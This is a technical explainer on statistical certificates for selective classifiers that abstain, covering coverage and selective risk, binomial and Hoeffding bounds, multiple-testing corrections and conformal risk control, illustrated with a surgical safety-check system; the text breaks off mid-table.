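# Certified error guarantees for selective classifiers trained on disputed expert labels

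## What does a certified error guarantee for an abstaining classifier promise?

A selective classifier is a classifier paired with a rule that decides whether to answer or abstain for each case. Researchers also call this classification with a reject option. In medical imaging, a common use, the system answers when its confidence is high and leaves the remaining cases to a doctor. A certified error guarantee, or certificate, is a statistical bound on the system's error rate, based on labelled cases that were not used in training.

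In gallbladder surgery, for example, guidelines recommend that the surgeon establish the "critical view of safety" before placing the first clip. This means dissecting until exactly two structures enter the gallbladder and the tissue around them is clear. Most bile duct injuries result from mistaking one structure for another. In *When accuracy hides risk*, Xiang, Yu and Xu (2026) studied a system that scores the video of the operation second by second and either confirms the view or prompts the surgeon to verify it. The dangerous error is a false confirmation, where the system confirms a view that the surgeon has not achieved. Three experts from a pool of twenty rated each video, and their majority vote on each of the view's three criteria set the reference label used to count errors. A later section discusses what an error means when the three experts disagree.

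### Coverage and selective risk

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, write a selective classifier as a pair $(f,g)$. The classifier $f$ assigns a label to any input $x$, and the selection function $g$ takes the value 1 (answer) or 0 (abstain):

$$(f,g)(x)=\begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } g(x)=1,\\ \text{abstain} & \text{if } g(x)=0.\end{cases}$$

In practice $g$ compares a confidence score $\kappa(x)$ with a threshold $\theta$, so that $g(x)=1$ exactly when $\kappa(x)\ge\theta$. For a neural network the score is often the largest class probability in its output layer. These probabilities need not be accurate, because the sets of cases the classifier can answer at different thresholds depend only on the order of the scores.

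Two quantities describe how the pair performs. Coverage is the share of cases that the selective classifier answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers:

$$\phi(f,g)=E[g(X)]=P(\text{answered}),\qquad R(f,g)=\frac{E[\ell(f(X),Y)\,g(X)]}{\phi(f,g)}=P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{answered}).$$

Here $\ell$ is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. If a system receives 200 cases, answers 150 and gets 6 of those wrong, its coverage is 75% and its selective risk is 6/150, or 4%. The 50 unanswered cases do not count toward the risk.

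Raising the threshold lowers coverage, and it also lowers risk if the score ranks cases well. The risk-coverage curve plots risk against coverage. Geifman and El-Yaniv traced several points on this curve for a network that sorts CIFAR-10's small photographs into ten classes. The network was wrong on about 6.5% of the images when it answered all of them.

| Target for the selective risk | Coverage on test images | Error rate among answered test images |
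|---|---|---|
| 1% | 78.6% | 0.9% |
| 2% | 84.7% | 1.5% |
| 4% | 93.2% | 3.8% |
| 6% | 97.8% | 5.7% |

*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) compares real systems with an ideal score that ranks every correct answer ahead of every wrong one. If $f$ is right on a share $a$ of all cases, the ideal score gives zero risk up to coverage $a$, and a risk of $1-a/c$ at any higher coverage $c$. For the CIFAR-10 network, this would mean no errors up to about 93.5% coverage, where the real score had a risk of nearly 4%. Rabanser and Papernot trace the shortfall to several causes, including defects in the model or its ranking, noise from a finite sample, and ambiguous inputs, whose labels even the best possible rule sometimes gets wrong.

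The trade-off between errors and rejections was studied long before deep learning. Chow (1957) treated character recognition as a statistical decision problem, with a weight for each error, rejection and correct reading. Suppose an error has a loss of 1, a rejection has a loss of $d$ and a correct answer has no loss. Answering with the most probable class then has an expected loss of one minus that class's probability, so the machine should reject whenever the largest class probability is below $1-d$. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) gives this as Chow's rule. Chow's later paper, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), derived a general relation between the error and rejection probabilities of the optimal system. Both papers assume that the designer knows the underlying distributions. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*,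 dropped that assumption, adopted the name "selective classification" and asked what a learner can guarantee from a finite sample when some available classifier labels every input correctly. Geifman and El-Yaniv then studied the question for deep networks and replaced Chow's weights with a target error rate, since few people can say what loss to assign when an autopilot hands control back to the driver.

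### Selective risk and the false-confirmation rate

A system like the surgical one either confirms a case or abstains. Its errors have two relevant rates. The selective risk is the share of confirmations that are wrong. The false-confirmation rate is the share of truly negative cases that the system confirms, $P(\text{confirmed}\mid\text{negative})$. Both rates have the same numerator but different denominators, so they can differ greatly.

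Take 1,000 cases, of which 800 are negative and 200 positive. The system confirms 5% of the negatives and 20% of the positives.

| | Confirmed | Not confirmed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 40 | 760 | 800 |
| Positive | 40 | 160 | 200 |
| Total | 80 | 920 | 1,000 |

The false-confirmation rate is 40/800, or 5%. The selective risk is 40/80, so half of all confirmations are wrong. Coverage is 8%. In general, with $F$ for the false-confirmation rate, $s$ for the share of positives that the system confirms and $\pi$ for the share of cases that are negative,

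$$P(\text{negative}\mid\text{confirmed})=\frac{\pi F}{\pi F+(1-\pi)s}.$$

The formula also shows that the selective risk depends on the mix of cases. If only 500 of the 1,000 cases were negative, the same system would confirm 25 negatives and 100 positives. One confirmation in five would then be wrong, although the false-confirmation rate would still be 5%.

The surgical study shows the same pattern in real data. With a threshold meant to hold the average false-confirmation rate at 10%, the main system that Xiang and colleagues tested wrongly confirmed 25 of 238 negative videos, or 10.5%. Those 25 made up 46% of its 54 confirmations. A stricter threshold cut false confirmations to 7, or 2.9% of negative videos, but it also cut correct confirmations from 29 to 8, so 7 of the 15 confirmations (47%) were still wrong. The researchers also tried to certify the share of wrong confirmations directly,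 but on their development data they could not certify any threshold at 30% or less.

A bound on the false-confirmation rate limits how often the system confirms that the view was achieved when it was not, which is a sensible thing to control in a safety check. It does not limit the share of confirmations that are wrong, although a surgeon who hears that the system has "a 5% error rate" will probably take it to mean that a confirmation is right 95% of the time. Because the two bounds are easy to confuse, any certificate has to state which one it concerns.

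### Training, calibration and deployment

Developers fit the classifier, and usually its confidence score, on a training set. They cannot set the threshold on the same cases, because a network makes fewer errors and gives higher scores on cases it was trained on than on new ones. They set it on a calibration set instead, made up of labelled cases kept out of training. Angelopoulos and Bates (2022), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, suggest holding back a moderate number of cases, such as 500. Geifman and El-Yaniv used about 5,000 images to set their CIFAR-10 thresholds and another 5,000 to test whether the bounds held.

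The risk $R(f,g)$ in a certificate is the error rate in the deployment population, the still unlabeled cases that the system will receive in use. An assumption called exchangeability connects the calibration set to that population. It means that every ordering of the calibration cases and the next deployment case was equally likely, so nothing about the cases reveals which one came last. Independent draws from a single population satisfy this condition, and the certificates of Geifman and El-Yaniv and of Xiang and colleagues assume such draws.

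Beyond exchangeability, these methods assume nothing about the classifier's quality or the data's distribution, which is their main attraction. But exchangeability is easily broken, for example when a hospital buys a new camera or starts to receive harder referrals. In the surgical study, the view was achieved in 29% of the training videos but only 21% of the test videos, and videos from the same centre are not independent of one another. Xiang and colleagues concede that, for these and other reasons, no finite-sample guarantee covers their system exactly as deployed.

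### Alpha and delta

A certificate has two parameters. The level $\alpha$ is the highest error rate that the user will tolerate. The number $\delta$ limits the chance that the certifying procedure goes wrong. For the selective risk, the guarantee reads

$$\Pr_{\text{calibration set}}\{R(f,g)>\alpha\}\le\delta.$$

The probability is over the draw of the calibration set. Once the developers have drawn that set and fixed the threshold, the risk in the deployment population is fixed but unknown, and it either exceeds $\alpha$ or does not. If 100 hospitals each drew their own calibration set and ran the procedure with $\delta=0.1$, on average at most ten would get a system whose risk exceeds $\alpha$. No hospital could tell from its own data whether it was one of them. Geifman and El-Yaniv used a much smaller $\delta$ of 0.001.

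Bounds of this older kind also require the user to choose a single target $\alpha$ in advance, as *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) points out. If the user tries many levels on one calibration set and keeps the most attractive result, the original $\delta$ no longer applies.

Many methods give a weaker guarantee, which holds only on average over calibration sets: $E[R]\le\alpha$. The difference is easiest to see with the false-confirmation rate. Suppose the calibration set contains 99 negative cases with distinct scores, and the developers set the threshold at the 90th smallest score and confirm only cases that score higher. The 99 scores divide the line into 100 gaps, and by exchangeability a new negative case's score is equally likely to fall in any of them. Ten gaps lie above the threshold, so the chance of a false confirmation is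 exactly 10%.

That figure is an average over all the calibration sets that the developers might have drawn, but they have drawn only one. The false-confirmation rate for a given calibration set depends on where its 90th score falls. When the draws are independent and the scores continuous, the rate follows a Beta(10, 90) distribution across calibration sets, with a mean of 10% and a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. The average guarantee therefore holds exactly, but the hospital has roughly a 46% chance of getting a system whose false-confirmation rate exceeds the 10% limit, and about a 6% chance of getting one whose rate exceeds 15%.

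More data narrows this spread. Angelopoulos and Bates derive the same distribution for conformal prediction, a family of methods that output a set of candidate labels instead of a single label. These methods guarantee set coverage, the probability that the set contains the label. With 1,000 calibration cases and a target of 90%, set coverage typically lies between 88% and 92%. Even with a narrow spread centred on the target, a large share of calibration sets fail to meet it. To give a high-probability certificate, a procedure raises the threshold until at most a fraction $\delta$ of calibration sets fail. The next section describes such procedures.

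Xiang and colleagues illustrated the gap by drawing 1,000 resampled calibration sets from their 700 development videos, which they treated as the whole population. Each rule had to meet several error limits at once. With their main scorer, a rule that kept each error rate within its limit on average broke at least one limit in 32% of the resamples, while the certified rule, with $\delta$ at 10%, broke at least one in 1.6%. The resamples reuse the development videos, so this comparison does not test either rule on new data.

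### Individual cases, subgroups and coverage

A certificate bounds an error rate over a population. If the selective risk is 5%, the classifier is wrong on a randomly chosen answered case with probability 5%, but the chance of error on images like a particular patient's may be far higher or lower. A separate guarantee for each input would address this, but Angelopoulos and Bates report that, for conformal prediction, such a guarantee is impossible in general without further assumptions.

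Subgroups pose the same difficulty on a larger scale. In one of their examples, group A makes up 90% of the population and group B 10%. The method's label sets always contain the right label for people in A and never for people in B. Coverage is the guaranteed 90%, but the method is useless for B. The same can happen with selective risk. Suppose a classifier answers 1,000 cases, with 9 errors in 900 cases from one hospital and 41 errors in 100 cases from another. The overall risk is 5%, but the error rate at the second hospital is 41%. A bound for a particular group needs its own certificate and enough calibration cases from that group.

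The bound on the risk also doesn't guarantee any minimum coverage. El-Yaniv and Wiener remark that rejecting everything trivially achieves zero risk. A threshold above every possible score would do this. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) distinguishes two ways of posing the problem. One fixes the risk and maximizes coverage, and the other fixes a minimum coverage and minimizes risk. Geifman and El-Yaniv's certificate follows the first approach, so its coverage depends on the score and the data. With a target of 2% on CIFAR-100, a harder benchmark with 100 classes, their network answered only 21% of the test images.

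## How is an abstention threshold certified?

Certifying a single threshold is simple if the developers fix it before they look at the calibration labels. In practice, they use the calibration set both to choose the threshold and to certify it, and most of the methods below are designed to account for this.

### One threshold, fixed in advance

Suppose the developers fix a threshold $\theta$ and run the classifier on $m$ calibration cases drawn independently from the deployment population. On each case it abstains, answers correctly or answers wrongly. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) gives a short proof that, if the classifier answered $n$ of the cases, the number of errors among them has a binomial distribution with $n$ trials and error probability $R$, the selective risk.

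The developers observe $k$ errors and want an upper limit on $R$. They find the error rate $b$ at which a count of $k$ or fewer would have probability exactly $\delta$:

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{n}{j}b^{j}(1-b)^{n-j}=\delta.$$

The solution, $b$, is the exact binomial bound, also known as the Clopper-Pearson bound. The true risk exceeds $b$ only if the developers have seen an unusually low error count, which happens for at most a fraction $\delta$ of calibration sets. Geifman and El-Yaniv use the same equation and stress that no tighter bound is possible in this setting.

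If a classifier makes 10 errors in 200 answered cases, its observed error rate is 5%. With $\delta=0.1$, the upper bound on its true risk is 7.6%, because a classifier with a true risk of 7.6% would make 10 or fewer errors in 200 answers one time in ten. The developers can therefore certify a limit of 8% but not 7%. With $\delta=0.01$, the bound rises to 9.8%.

### Why the best-looking threshold needs a stricter test

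The bound holds for a single threshold that the developers chose without using the labels. It fails if they compute it at many thresholds and keep one that looks good, because this makes them more likely to pick a threshold where the error count is low by chance.

Testing several thresholds and accepting any that passes raises the chance of a false certificate. Suppose the confidence score is pure noise and the true risk is just over 10% at every threshold, so no threshold should be certified at $\alpha=10\%$. With $\delta=0.1$, the exact bound drops below 10% if the classifier makes no errors on its 22 highest-scoring calibration cases, at most one error on the top 38, or at most two on the top 52. Developers who run only the test on 22 cases issue a false certificate 9.8% of the time, within the 10% that $\delta$ allows. The rate rises to 14.3% if they also test the top 38 and accept either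 result, and to 17.3% if they use all three tests.

The increase is modest because the three sets of cases overlap, so their error counts tend to rise and fall together. Statisticians use the term "multiplicity problem" for the growing chance of at least one false result as more tests are run. With twenty independent tests at the same level, the chance of at least one false certificate would be about 88%.

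### Selection with Guaranteed Risk

Geifman and El-Yaniv dealt with multiplicity by testing only a few thresholds. Their algorithm, Selection with Guaranteed Risk, runs a binary search:

1. Sort the $m$ calibration cases by confidence score.
2. Set the threshold at the middle score, so that the classifier answers the upper half of the cases.
3. Count the errors among the answered cases and compute the exact bound, with $\delta/\lceil\log_2 m\rceil$ in place of $\delta$.
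4. If the bound is below the target, move halfway toward the lowest score still in play, to answer more cases. Otherwise move halfway toward the highest.
5. Repeat for $\lceil\log_2 m\rceil$ steps, then return the last threshold together with its bound.

With 5,000 calibration cases the search takes 13 steps, so each bound may fail with probability $\delta/13$. The chance that any of the 13 fails is at most the sum of their separate chances, which is $\delta$. Nearly every method in this section uses this inequality, called the union bound.

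In the CIFAR-10 results of the previous section, the row for a 2% target had a test error of 1.5%, and the algorithm's bound, with $\delta=0.001$, was 1.99%. On the calibration images, the network answered 84.8% of about 5,000 with an error rate of 1.60%, or 68 errors in roughly 4,240 answers. The exact bound for those counts is about 2.5% at $\delta/13$, and about 2.3% even at the undivided $\delta$, so the reported 1.99% is hard to reconcile with the formula. The test error stayed below the target, but the row is weak evidence for a guarantee at the 99.9% level.

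Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, object to using binary search, which relies on risk falling as the threshold gets stricter. Selective risk can rise instead, because a stricter threshold removes correct answers as well as wrong ones. Suppose a classifier is overconfident on one unusual type of input, and that 1,000 calibration cases include 20 errors among the 100 highest scores and none among the next 700. The target risk is 5% and $\delta$ is 0.1, so each of the ten search steps uses 0.01. The first step tests the top 500 cases, finds 20 errors and computes a bound of about 6.5%. The search then moves to stricter thresholds, where the error rate is higher. It never tests the top 800 cases, where the same 20 errors give a bound of about 4.1%.

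In this example the algorithm loses coverage but does not issue a false certificate, provided that the user relies on the bound it returns rather than the target they entered. Geifman and El-Yaniv acknowledge that the bound can be far from the target when the score is badly skewed.

A gap in the proof is more troublesome. The proof applies the exact bound to each threshold as though the developers had fixed that threshold beforehand. But every threshold is the score of a calibration case, and from the second step on, the labels determine which score comes next. By the fifth step the search may have reached any of 16 thresholds, depending on the labels already used. Dividing $\delta$ by 13 corrects for 13 tests fixed in advance, but the search uses the labels to choose its tests from thousands of candidates. Dividing $\delta$ by the number of thresholds the search could reach would be safe,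 but would give a much looser bound.

When the threshold is itself a calibration score, a less demanding remedy is to fix its rank in advance. *Certified by Abstention* (2026) considers a rule that uses, say, the 201st highest score. Given the value $t$ of that score, the 200 cases above it are independent draws from the cases that score above $t$, so their error count is still binomial. The boundary case is not such a draw, because its score is exactly $t$, so the developers should leave it out of the count. They may include it if an error is at least as likely at the threshold as it is on average above it, as would be true of a sensible score. Leaving it out barely changes the bound. With 10 errors, counting 199 cases instead of 200 raises it from 7.60% to 7.64%.

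*When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) applies Selection with Guaranteed Risk to software that identifies molecules from mass spectra, using the same binary search and the same division of $\delta$. Its bound also holds for a fixed threshold.

### Learn then Test

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Learn then Test*, recast the whole problem as one of testing many hypotheses. The developers first list $N$ candidate thresholds without using the calibration labels. For each threshold $\theta_j$ the null hypothesis is that its risk exceeds $\alpha$, and rejecting that hypothesis certifies the threshold. If the classifier answers $n_j$ calibration cases at $\theta_j$ and gets $k_j$ of them wrong, the p-value is

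$$p_j=P\big(\text{Bin}(n_j,\alpha)\le k_j\big),$$

the chance of so few errors if the risk were exactly $\alpha$. For 10 errors in 200 answers it is 0.069 at $\alpha=8\%$ and 0.0081 at $\alpha=10\%$. Asking whether $p_j\le\delta$ is the same as asking whether the exact bound is at most $\alpha$, so for a single threshold nothing has changed.

The developers can now use any standard procedure that limits the chance of even one false rejection. The simplest is the Bonferroni correction, which certifies $\theta_j$ if $p_j\le\delta/N$. With $\delta=0.1$, the p-value of 0.0081 passes if there are at most 12 candidates, while the p-value of 0.069 fails with two or more. The developers may then choose any certified threshold, even using the same calibration data, because with probability at least $1-\delta$ all of them are safe. They will usually choose the one with the highest coverage.

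A Bonferroni correction makes thresholds harder to certify on a fine grid. In an experiment on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, Angelopoulos and colleagues used thresholds from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.001. With $\delta$ set to 0.1, a Bonferroni correction over this grid tests each threshold at a level of about 0.0001. This is stricter than necessary, because neighbouring thresholds share most of their answered cases and tend to pass or fail together, so the actual chance of a false certificate is typically far below $\delta$.

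Fixed-sequence testing avoids the correction. The developers choose an order in advance, normally from the strictest threshold to the most permissive, and test each threshold at the full level $\delta$. They stop at the first failure and keep every threshold that passed before it. The procedure can certify an unsafe threshold only if the first threshold in the order whose risk exceeds $\alpha$ passes its test. Which threshold that is depends on the population and the chosen order, not on the calibration sample, so the probability of certifying any unsafe threshold is at most $\delta$. This holds even if the risk doesn't fall steadily as the threshold rises. A poor order reduces coverage but doesn't invalidate the certificate.

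In their experiments, Angelopoulos and colleagues certified considerably more with fixed-sequence testing than with Bonferroni. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026), which studies abstention by medical language models, prefers Bonferroni for selective risk. At the strictest thresholds the classifier answers very few cases, so one confident mistake can stop fixed-sequence testing before it certifies any threshold. In the noise example above, a sequence that starts with the top 22 cases stops at once if one of them is wrong, even if the error rate is very low at looser thresholds. Bonferroni tests every threshold regardless of where the errors fall. Which procedure certifies more depends on how the errors are spread over the scores, and the developers have to choose one before they see that spread in the calibration set.

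Angelopoulos and colleagues also describe a version with $L$ starting points, each beginning its own walk at level $\delta/L$, so an early error in one walk doesn't stop the others. *I-CALM* (2026) uses this version to set abstention thresholds for language models. *Available Guardrails* (2026) uses extra labels instead. It orders the thresholds using one labelled sample, then tests them on a second, independent sample. A poor first sample can lead to a poor order, but it can't raise the chance of a false certificate, because the order is fixed before the second sample is used.

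*Unanimously Wrong* also tests its Learn then Test certificates on 50 random splits of the questions into calibration and test sets. None of the certificates had a test risk above the target, whereas a naive rule that set the threshold from calibration quantiles did exceed it. This suggests that the certificates don't fail grossly, but 50 splits are too few to confirm that the failure rate is at most a small $\delta$. Even if the splits were independent, which they are not, zero failures in 50 would only show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 6%.

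The same method can test several requirements at once. A threshold that must meet two error limits has two p-values, and the developers compare the larger one with the required level. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* combines the limit on selective risk with a minimum coverage, and computes an exact lower bound on coverage. If no setting on the grid passes both tests, the procedure reports that the request is infeasible rather than meeting the risk limit by abstaining on everything.

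### Risks that can only fall as the threshold rises

The false-confirmation rate needs no correction for multiplicity, however many thresholds the developers examine. Its denominator is the number of negative cases, which is the same at every threshold, and raising the threshold never makes the system confirm more of them. The true rate and the count of false confirmations in the calibration set are therefore both monotone, meaning that neither increases as the threshold rises.

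Let $\theta^*$ be the threshold at which the true rate equals $\alpha$. Every unsafe threshold lies below it. If the developers certify an unsafe threshold because its count of false confirmations was low enough, $\theta^*$ would have passed the same test, since its count is no higher. The probability that $\theta^*$ passes is at most $\delta$, so the probability of certifying any unsafe threshold is also at most $\delta$.

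Suppose the calibration set has 200 negative cases, with $\alpha=10\%$ and $\delta=0.1$. If the true false-confirmation rate were 10%, the chance of 14 or fewer false confirmations would be 9.3%, and the chance of 15 or fewer would be 14.3%. The developers can allow at most 14, because the chance must not exceed $\delta$. They set the threshold at the 15th highest score among the negative cases and confirm only cases that score strictly higher. The false-confirmation rate then exceeds 10% for 9.3% of calibration sets and averages about 7.5% across all of them.

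This shortcut doesn't work for selective risk. Lowering the threshold adds cases to both the numerator and the denominator, so an unsafe threshold can pass a test that higher thresholds fail.

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues avoid the problem for language models by controlling the share of all questions that the model answers incorrectly, rather than the share of answered questions. That rate is monotone, but a limit on it is also easier to meet than the same limit on selective risk. If a model answers 20% of questions and a quarter of its answers are wrong, the rate is 5% while the selective risk is 25%.

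### Bounds on the expected loss

Conformal risk control offers the weaker guarantee described in the previous section, which holds on average over calibration sets. It applies to any loss between 0 and 1 that never increases with the threshold. Writing $\hat L(\theta)$ for the average loss on the $m$ calibration cases, it chooses the lowest threshold for which

$$\frac{m}{m+1}\hat L(\theta)+\frac{1}{m+1}\le\alpha .$$

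The term $1/(m+1)$ allows for the next case having the worst possible loss. Suppose the developers already knew the next case's label and chose the lowest threshold that kept the average loss over all $m+1$ cases within $\alpha$. By exchangeability, the expected loss on the next case would also be at most $\alpha$. The rule's threshold is never lower than this one, so its expected loss is no higher if the loss is monotone.

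With the 200 negative cases and a limit of 10%, the rule allows 19 false confirmations, compared with 14 under the high-probability certificate. The average false-confirmation rate is just under 10%, but about 47% of calibration sets give a rate above 10%, similar to the earlier example with 99 cases. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues note that, by Markov's inequality, an expected risk of $\alpha$ implies a risk of at most $\alpha/\delta$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. For $\alpha=5\%$ and $\delta=0.1$, that limit is 50%.

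Conformal risk control does not apply directly to selective risk, so *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) first rewrites selective risk as an ordinary expected loss. A wrong answer has a loss of 1, a correct answer 0 and an abstention $\alpha$. The expected loss is at most $\alpha$ exactly when the selective risk is at most $\alpha$. But this loss is not monotone in the threshold, because a higher threshold turns some correct answers into abstentions and raises their loss from 0 to $\alpha$.

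*Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (Aldirawi, Li and Guo, 2026) revisits a counterexample that shows how badly the rule can then fail. The strictest threshold has no loss, and every other threshold has an expected loss of 15%. The calibration losses at different thresholds are independent. With 100 calibration cases and a target of 10%, each unsafe threshold looks acceptable about 5.5% of the time. The multiplicity problem therefore arises here too, although this guarantee holds only on average. With 50 unsafe thresholds, at least one looks acceptable 94% of the time, and the expected loss is 14.1%.

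Both 2026 papers restore a guarantee by adding an excess term to the limit. Aldirawi and colleagues show that with $N$ candidate thresholds and independent calibration cases, the expected loss is at most $\alpha+D$, where

$$D=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2N)}{2m}}+\frac{1}{2\sqrt{2m\ln(2N)}},$$

provided that the last threshold on the grid has an expected loss of at most $\alpha$. For 100 thresholds, $D$ is 5.6 percentage points with 1,000 calibration cases, 1.8 points with 10,000 and 0.8 points with 50,000. Doubling the number of thresholds hardly changes it. They also prove that no better analysis could make the excess shrink faster than $\sqrt{\ln N/m}$ for this selection rule in general.

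To restore the original limit, the developers can run the rule at $\alpha-D$. In an object-detection experiment with a target of 33%, Aldirawi and colleagues found that the test loss exceeded the target in about 48% of 3,000 random splits with the uncorrected rule and about 1% with the corrected rule. The 48% is consistent with an average guarantee because the uncorrected rule's mean loss was close to the target. The correction also made the prediction sets larger, raising the average number of detected objects from 5.1 to 8.7.

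The correction is harder to use for selective classification. The theorem requires a safe fallback at $\alpha-D$, and abstaining on everything doesn't qualify because its expected loss is exactly $\alpha$. The excess also grows when converted to selective risk, because the loss is averaged over all cases and the selective risk only over answered ones. At 50% coverage, an excess of 5.6 points in the loss allows an excess of about 11 points in the selective risk.

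Angelopoulos obtains a smaller excess by considering how much the result depends on any single calibration case. His excess term $\beta$ reflects how far the chosen threshold moves, counted in ranked cases, when one case is deleted. If the score ranks cases well, the error rate crosses $\alpha$ at one point and the threshold barely moves. If the error rate stays near $\alpha$ over a long stretch of ranked cases, one deletion can move the threshold much further. Here too, an excess of $\beta$ in the loss must be divided by the coverage to give the excess in the selective risk. The paper's corollary omits this division.

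On ImageNet, with 1,000 calibration images and a target accuracy of 90%, Angelopoulos estimated $\beta$ at 0.006. Accuracy among answered images was slightly below 90% without the correction and slightly above it with the correction. Learn then Test, run with $\delta=0.1$, was much more conservative and varied more from sample to sample, though its guarantee is also stronger. Angelopoulos estimates $\beta$ by resampling the calibration set, but leaves proving that this estimate is reliable to future work. Until that is proved, the corrected rule has good experimental support but no complete finite-sample guarantee.

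*Selective Conformal Risk Control* (Xu, Guo and Wei, 2025) studies systems that either abstain or output a set of candidate labels. One threshold determines whether the system answers, and another determines the size of the set. If developers choose the answering threshold from the calibration cases alone, the answered calibration cases and an answered new case are no longer exchangeable, because the new case had no part in the choice. Xu and colleagues restore exchangeability by including the new case's score when they compute the threshold. This doesn't require the new case's label, but the system has to repeat the calculation for each new case. A variant that needs less computation calculates the threshold once and has a high-probability guarantee instead. The two variants performed almost identically on two public datasets. Both meet the risk limit by enlarging the label set until the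 loss is low enough, which a classifier restricted to a single label cannot do.

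## How much calibration data does a certificate need, and what does it cost in coverage?

The exact binomial bound is lowest when the classifier makes no errors on the calibration cases it answers. A certificate therefore requires at least as many answered cases as it would take with no errors.

### The minimum for an error-free set

If the true selective risk were $\alpha$, the classifier would get $k$ answers in a row right with probability $(1-\alpha)^k$. The developers can certify $\alpha$ only when that probability is at most $\delta$, so they need

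$$(1-\alpha)^k\le\delta,\qquad\text{or}\qquad k\ge\frac{\ln\delta}{\ln(1-\alpha)}.$$

With $\delta=0.1$, the minimum is 22 answered cases for an error limit $\alpha$ of 10%, 45 for 5% and 230 for 1%. For small $\alpha$, the minimum is close to $\ln(1/\delta)/\alpha$, so halving the limit roughly doubles the data needed. Raising the confidence by cutting $\delta$ tenfold, from 0.1 to 0.01, only doubles the minimum, from 22 to 44 cases at a 10% limit.

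These are answered cases, so if the system answers 40% of inputs at the chosen threshold, the developers need about 55 calibration cases to expect 22 answers. For the false-confirmation rate, $k$ is the number of negative cases, whether or not the system confirms them. A later section applies the formula to disputed cases.

Most classifiers make some errors, and each error raises the number of calibration answers a certificate needs. At a 10% limit with $\delta=0.1$, a classifier with three errors needs 65 answers. An observed error rate of 5% passes with 80 answers, but a rate of 8% needs roughly 400 because it is much harder to distinguish from 10%.

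Searching for a threshold increases the number of cases needed. *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* (Zhou and Wang, 2026) used 200 calibration cases and treated each case's score as a candidate threshold. A Bonferroni correction tests each candidate at $\delta/200=0.0005$, which raises the minimum number of accepted cases for a 10% error limit from 22 to 73. The test is 200 times stricter but needs only 3.3 times as many cases, because the minimum depends on the logarithm of $\delta$. The classifier must be right on all of the 73 highest-confidence cases out of 200, and a single error raises the minimum to 96.

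### Hoeffding's bound and the betting bound

Many certificates use Hoeffding's bound instead of the exact one. It adds a margin to the observed average loss $\hat R$ on the $k$ answered cases:

$$\hat R+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2k}}.$$

Hoeffding's bound holds for any loss between 0 and 1, but its margin is the same however much the losses vary. *On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means* (2023) traces this to the worst-case assumption that the loss has a variance of 1/4, as it would if the classifier were wrong half the time. At an error rate of 10% the variance is 0.09, and at 1% it is about 0.01. With no observed errors, the bound requires $k\ge\ln(1/\delta)/(2\alpha^2)$. Because the error limit $\alpha$ is squared here, halving it quadruples the data required.

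| Limit $\alpha$ | Exact bound, one threshold | Exact bound, 200 thresholds | Hoeffding, one threshold | Hoeffding, 200 thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 | 73 | 116 | 381 |
| 5% | 45 | 149 | 461 | 1,521 |
| 1% | 230 | 757 | 11,513 | 38,005 |

Each entry is the number of error-free answers required at an overall $\delta$ of 0.1. For a 10% error limit and 200 thresholds, the exact bound requires 73 answers and Hoeffding's bound requires about 380. Zhou and Wang point out that with only 200 calibration cases, Hoeffding's bound could not certify this limit even for a perfect detector.

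The betting bound, which Waudby-Smith and Ramdas introduced in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (2020), adapts to the data. To test whether the risk could be as high as some value $R$, imagine a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets that losses will be lower than $R$. Before each case the gambler chooses a stake $\nu$ between 0 and 1. If the case then has loss $x$, the gambler's money is multiplied by

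$$1+\nu(R-x).$$

If the true average loss is $R$ or more, these bets don't make money on average, however the gambler varies the stakes. The chance that the gambler's money ever reaches $1/\delta$ is then at most $\delta$. If the money does reach $1/\delta$, the developers can rule out $R$ and every larger value. The upper bound is the lowest value they can rule out.

With $R=10\%$ and a stake of 1, each correct answer multiplies the money by 1.1. The money passes 10 units after 25 correct answers in a row, so the bound needs 25 cases here, while the exact bound needs 22. A single error would cost the gambler 90% of the money, so practical versions reduce the stake when past losses have varied a lot. Zhou and Wang also process the cases in random order, because sorting them by score would make later cases systematically riskier and invalidate the bound.

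In a check with 200 cases, a true error rate of 10% and $\delta=0.05$, the average upper bound was 18.7% with Hoeffding, 15.6% with betting and 14.3% with the exact method. Developers therefore have little reason to use the betting bound when an answer is simply right or wrong. But the exact bound relies on counting errors, so it doesn't apply to partial losses, such as the share of three experts who reject an answer, which can be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. Hoeffding's bound and the betting bound both handle such losses, and the betting bound is usually much tighter when most of them are small.

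### How often do uncertified thresholds fail?

Zhou and Wang compared certificates based on these three bounds against the common shortcut of picking the loosest threshold whose error rate on the calibration set is within the limit. They simulated scores from two normal distributions, one for errors and one for correct answers, with means 1.5 standard deviations apart. Each of 100 trials had 200 calibration cases and 5,000 test cases.

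The shortcut loosens the threshold until the observed error rate reaches the limit, so the true error rate will be too high about half the time. Choosing among 200 thresholds makes this more likely. At a 5% limit, the shortcut exceeded the limit in 49% of trials when a tenth of all cases were errors, 73% when three tenths were, and 70% when half were. The certified rules never exceeded their limits in 2,700 synthetic runs, but at the 5% limit they answered less than 1% of cases.

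The rules are easier to compare at looser limits. The third column below gives the highest coverage at which the true risk stays within the limit, calculated from the two normal distributions. The other columns give each rule's average coverage, and the last also shows how often the shortcut exceeded the limit.

| Errors among all cases | Limit | Highest possible coverage | Hoeffding | Betting | Exact | Uncertified (over limit) |
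|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
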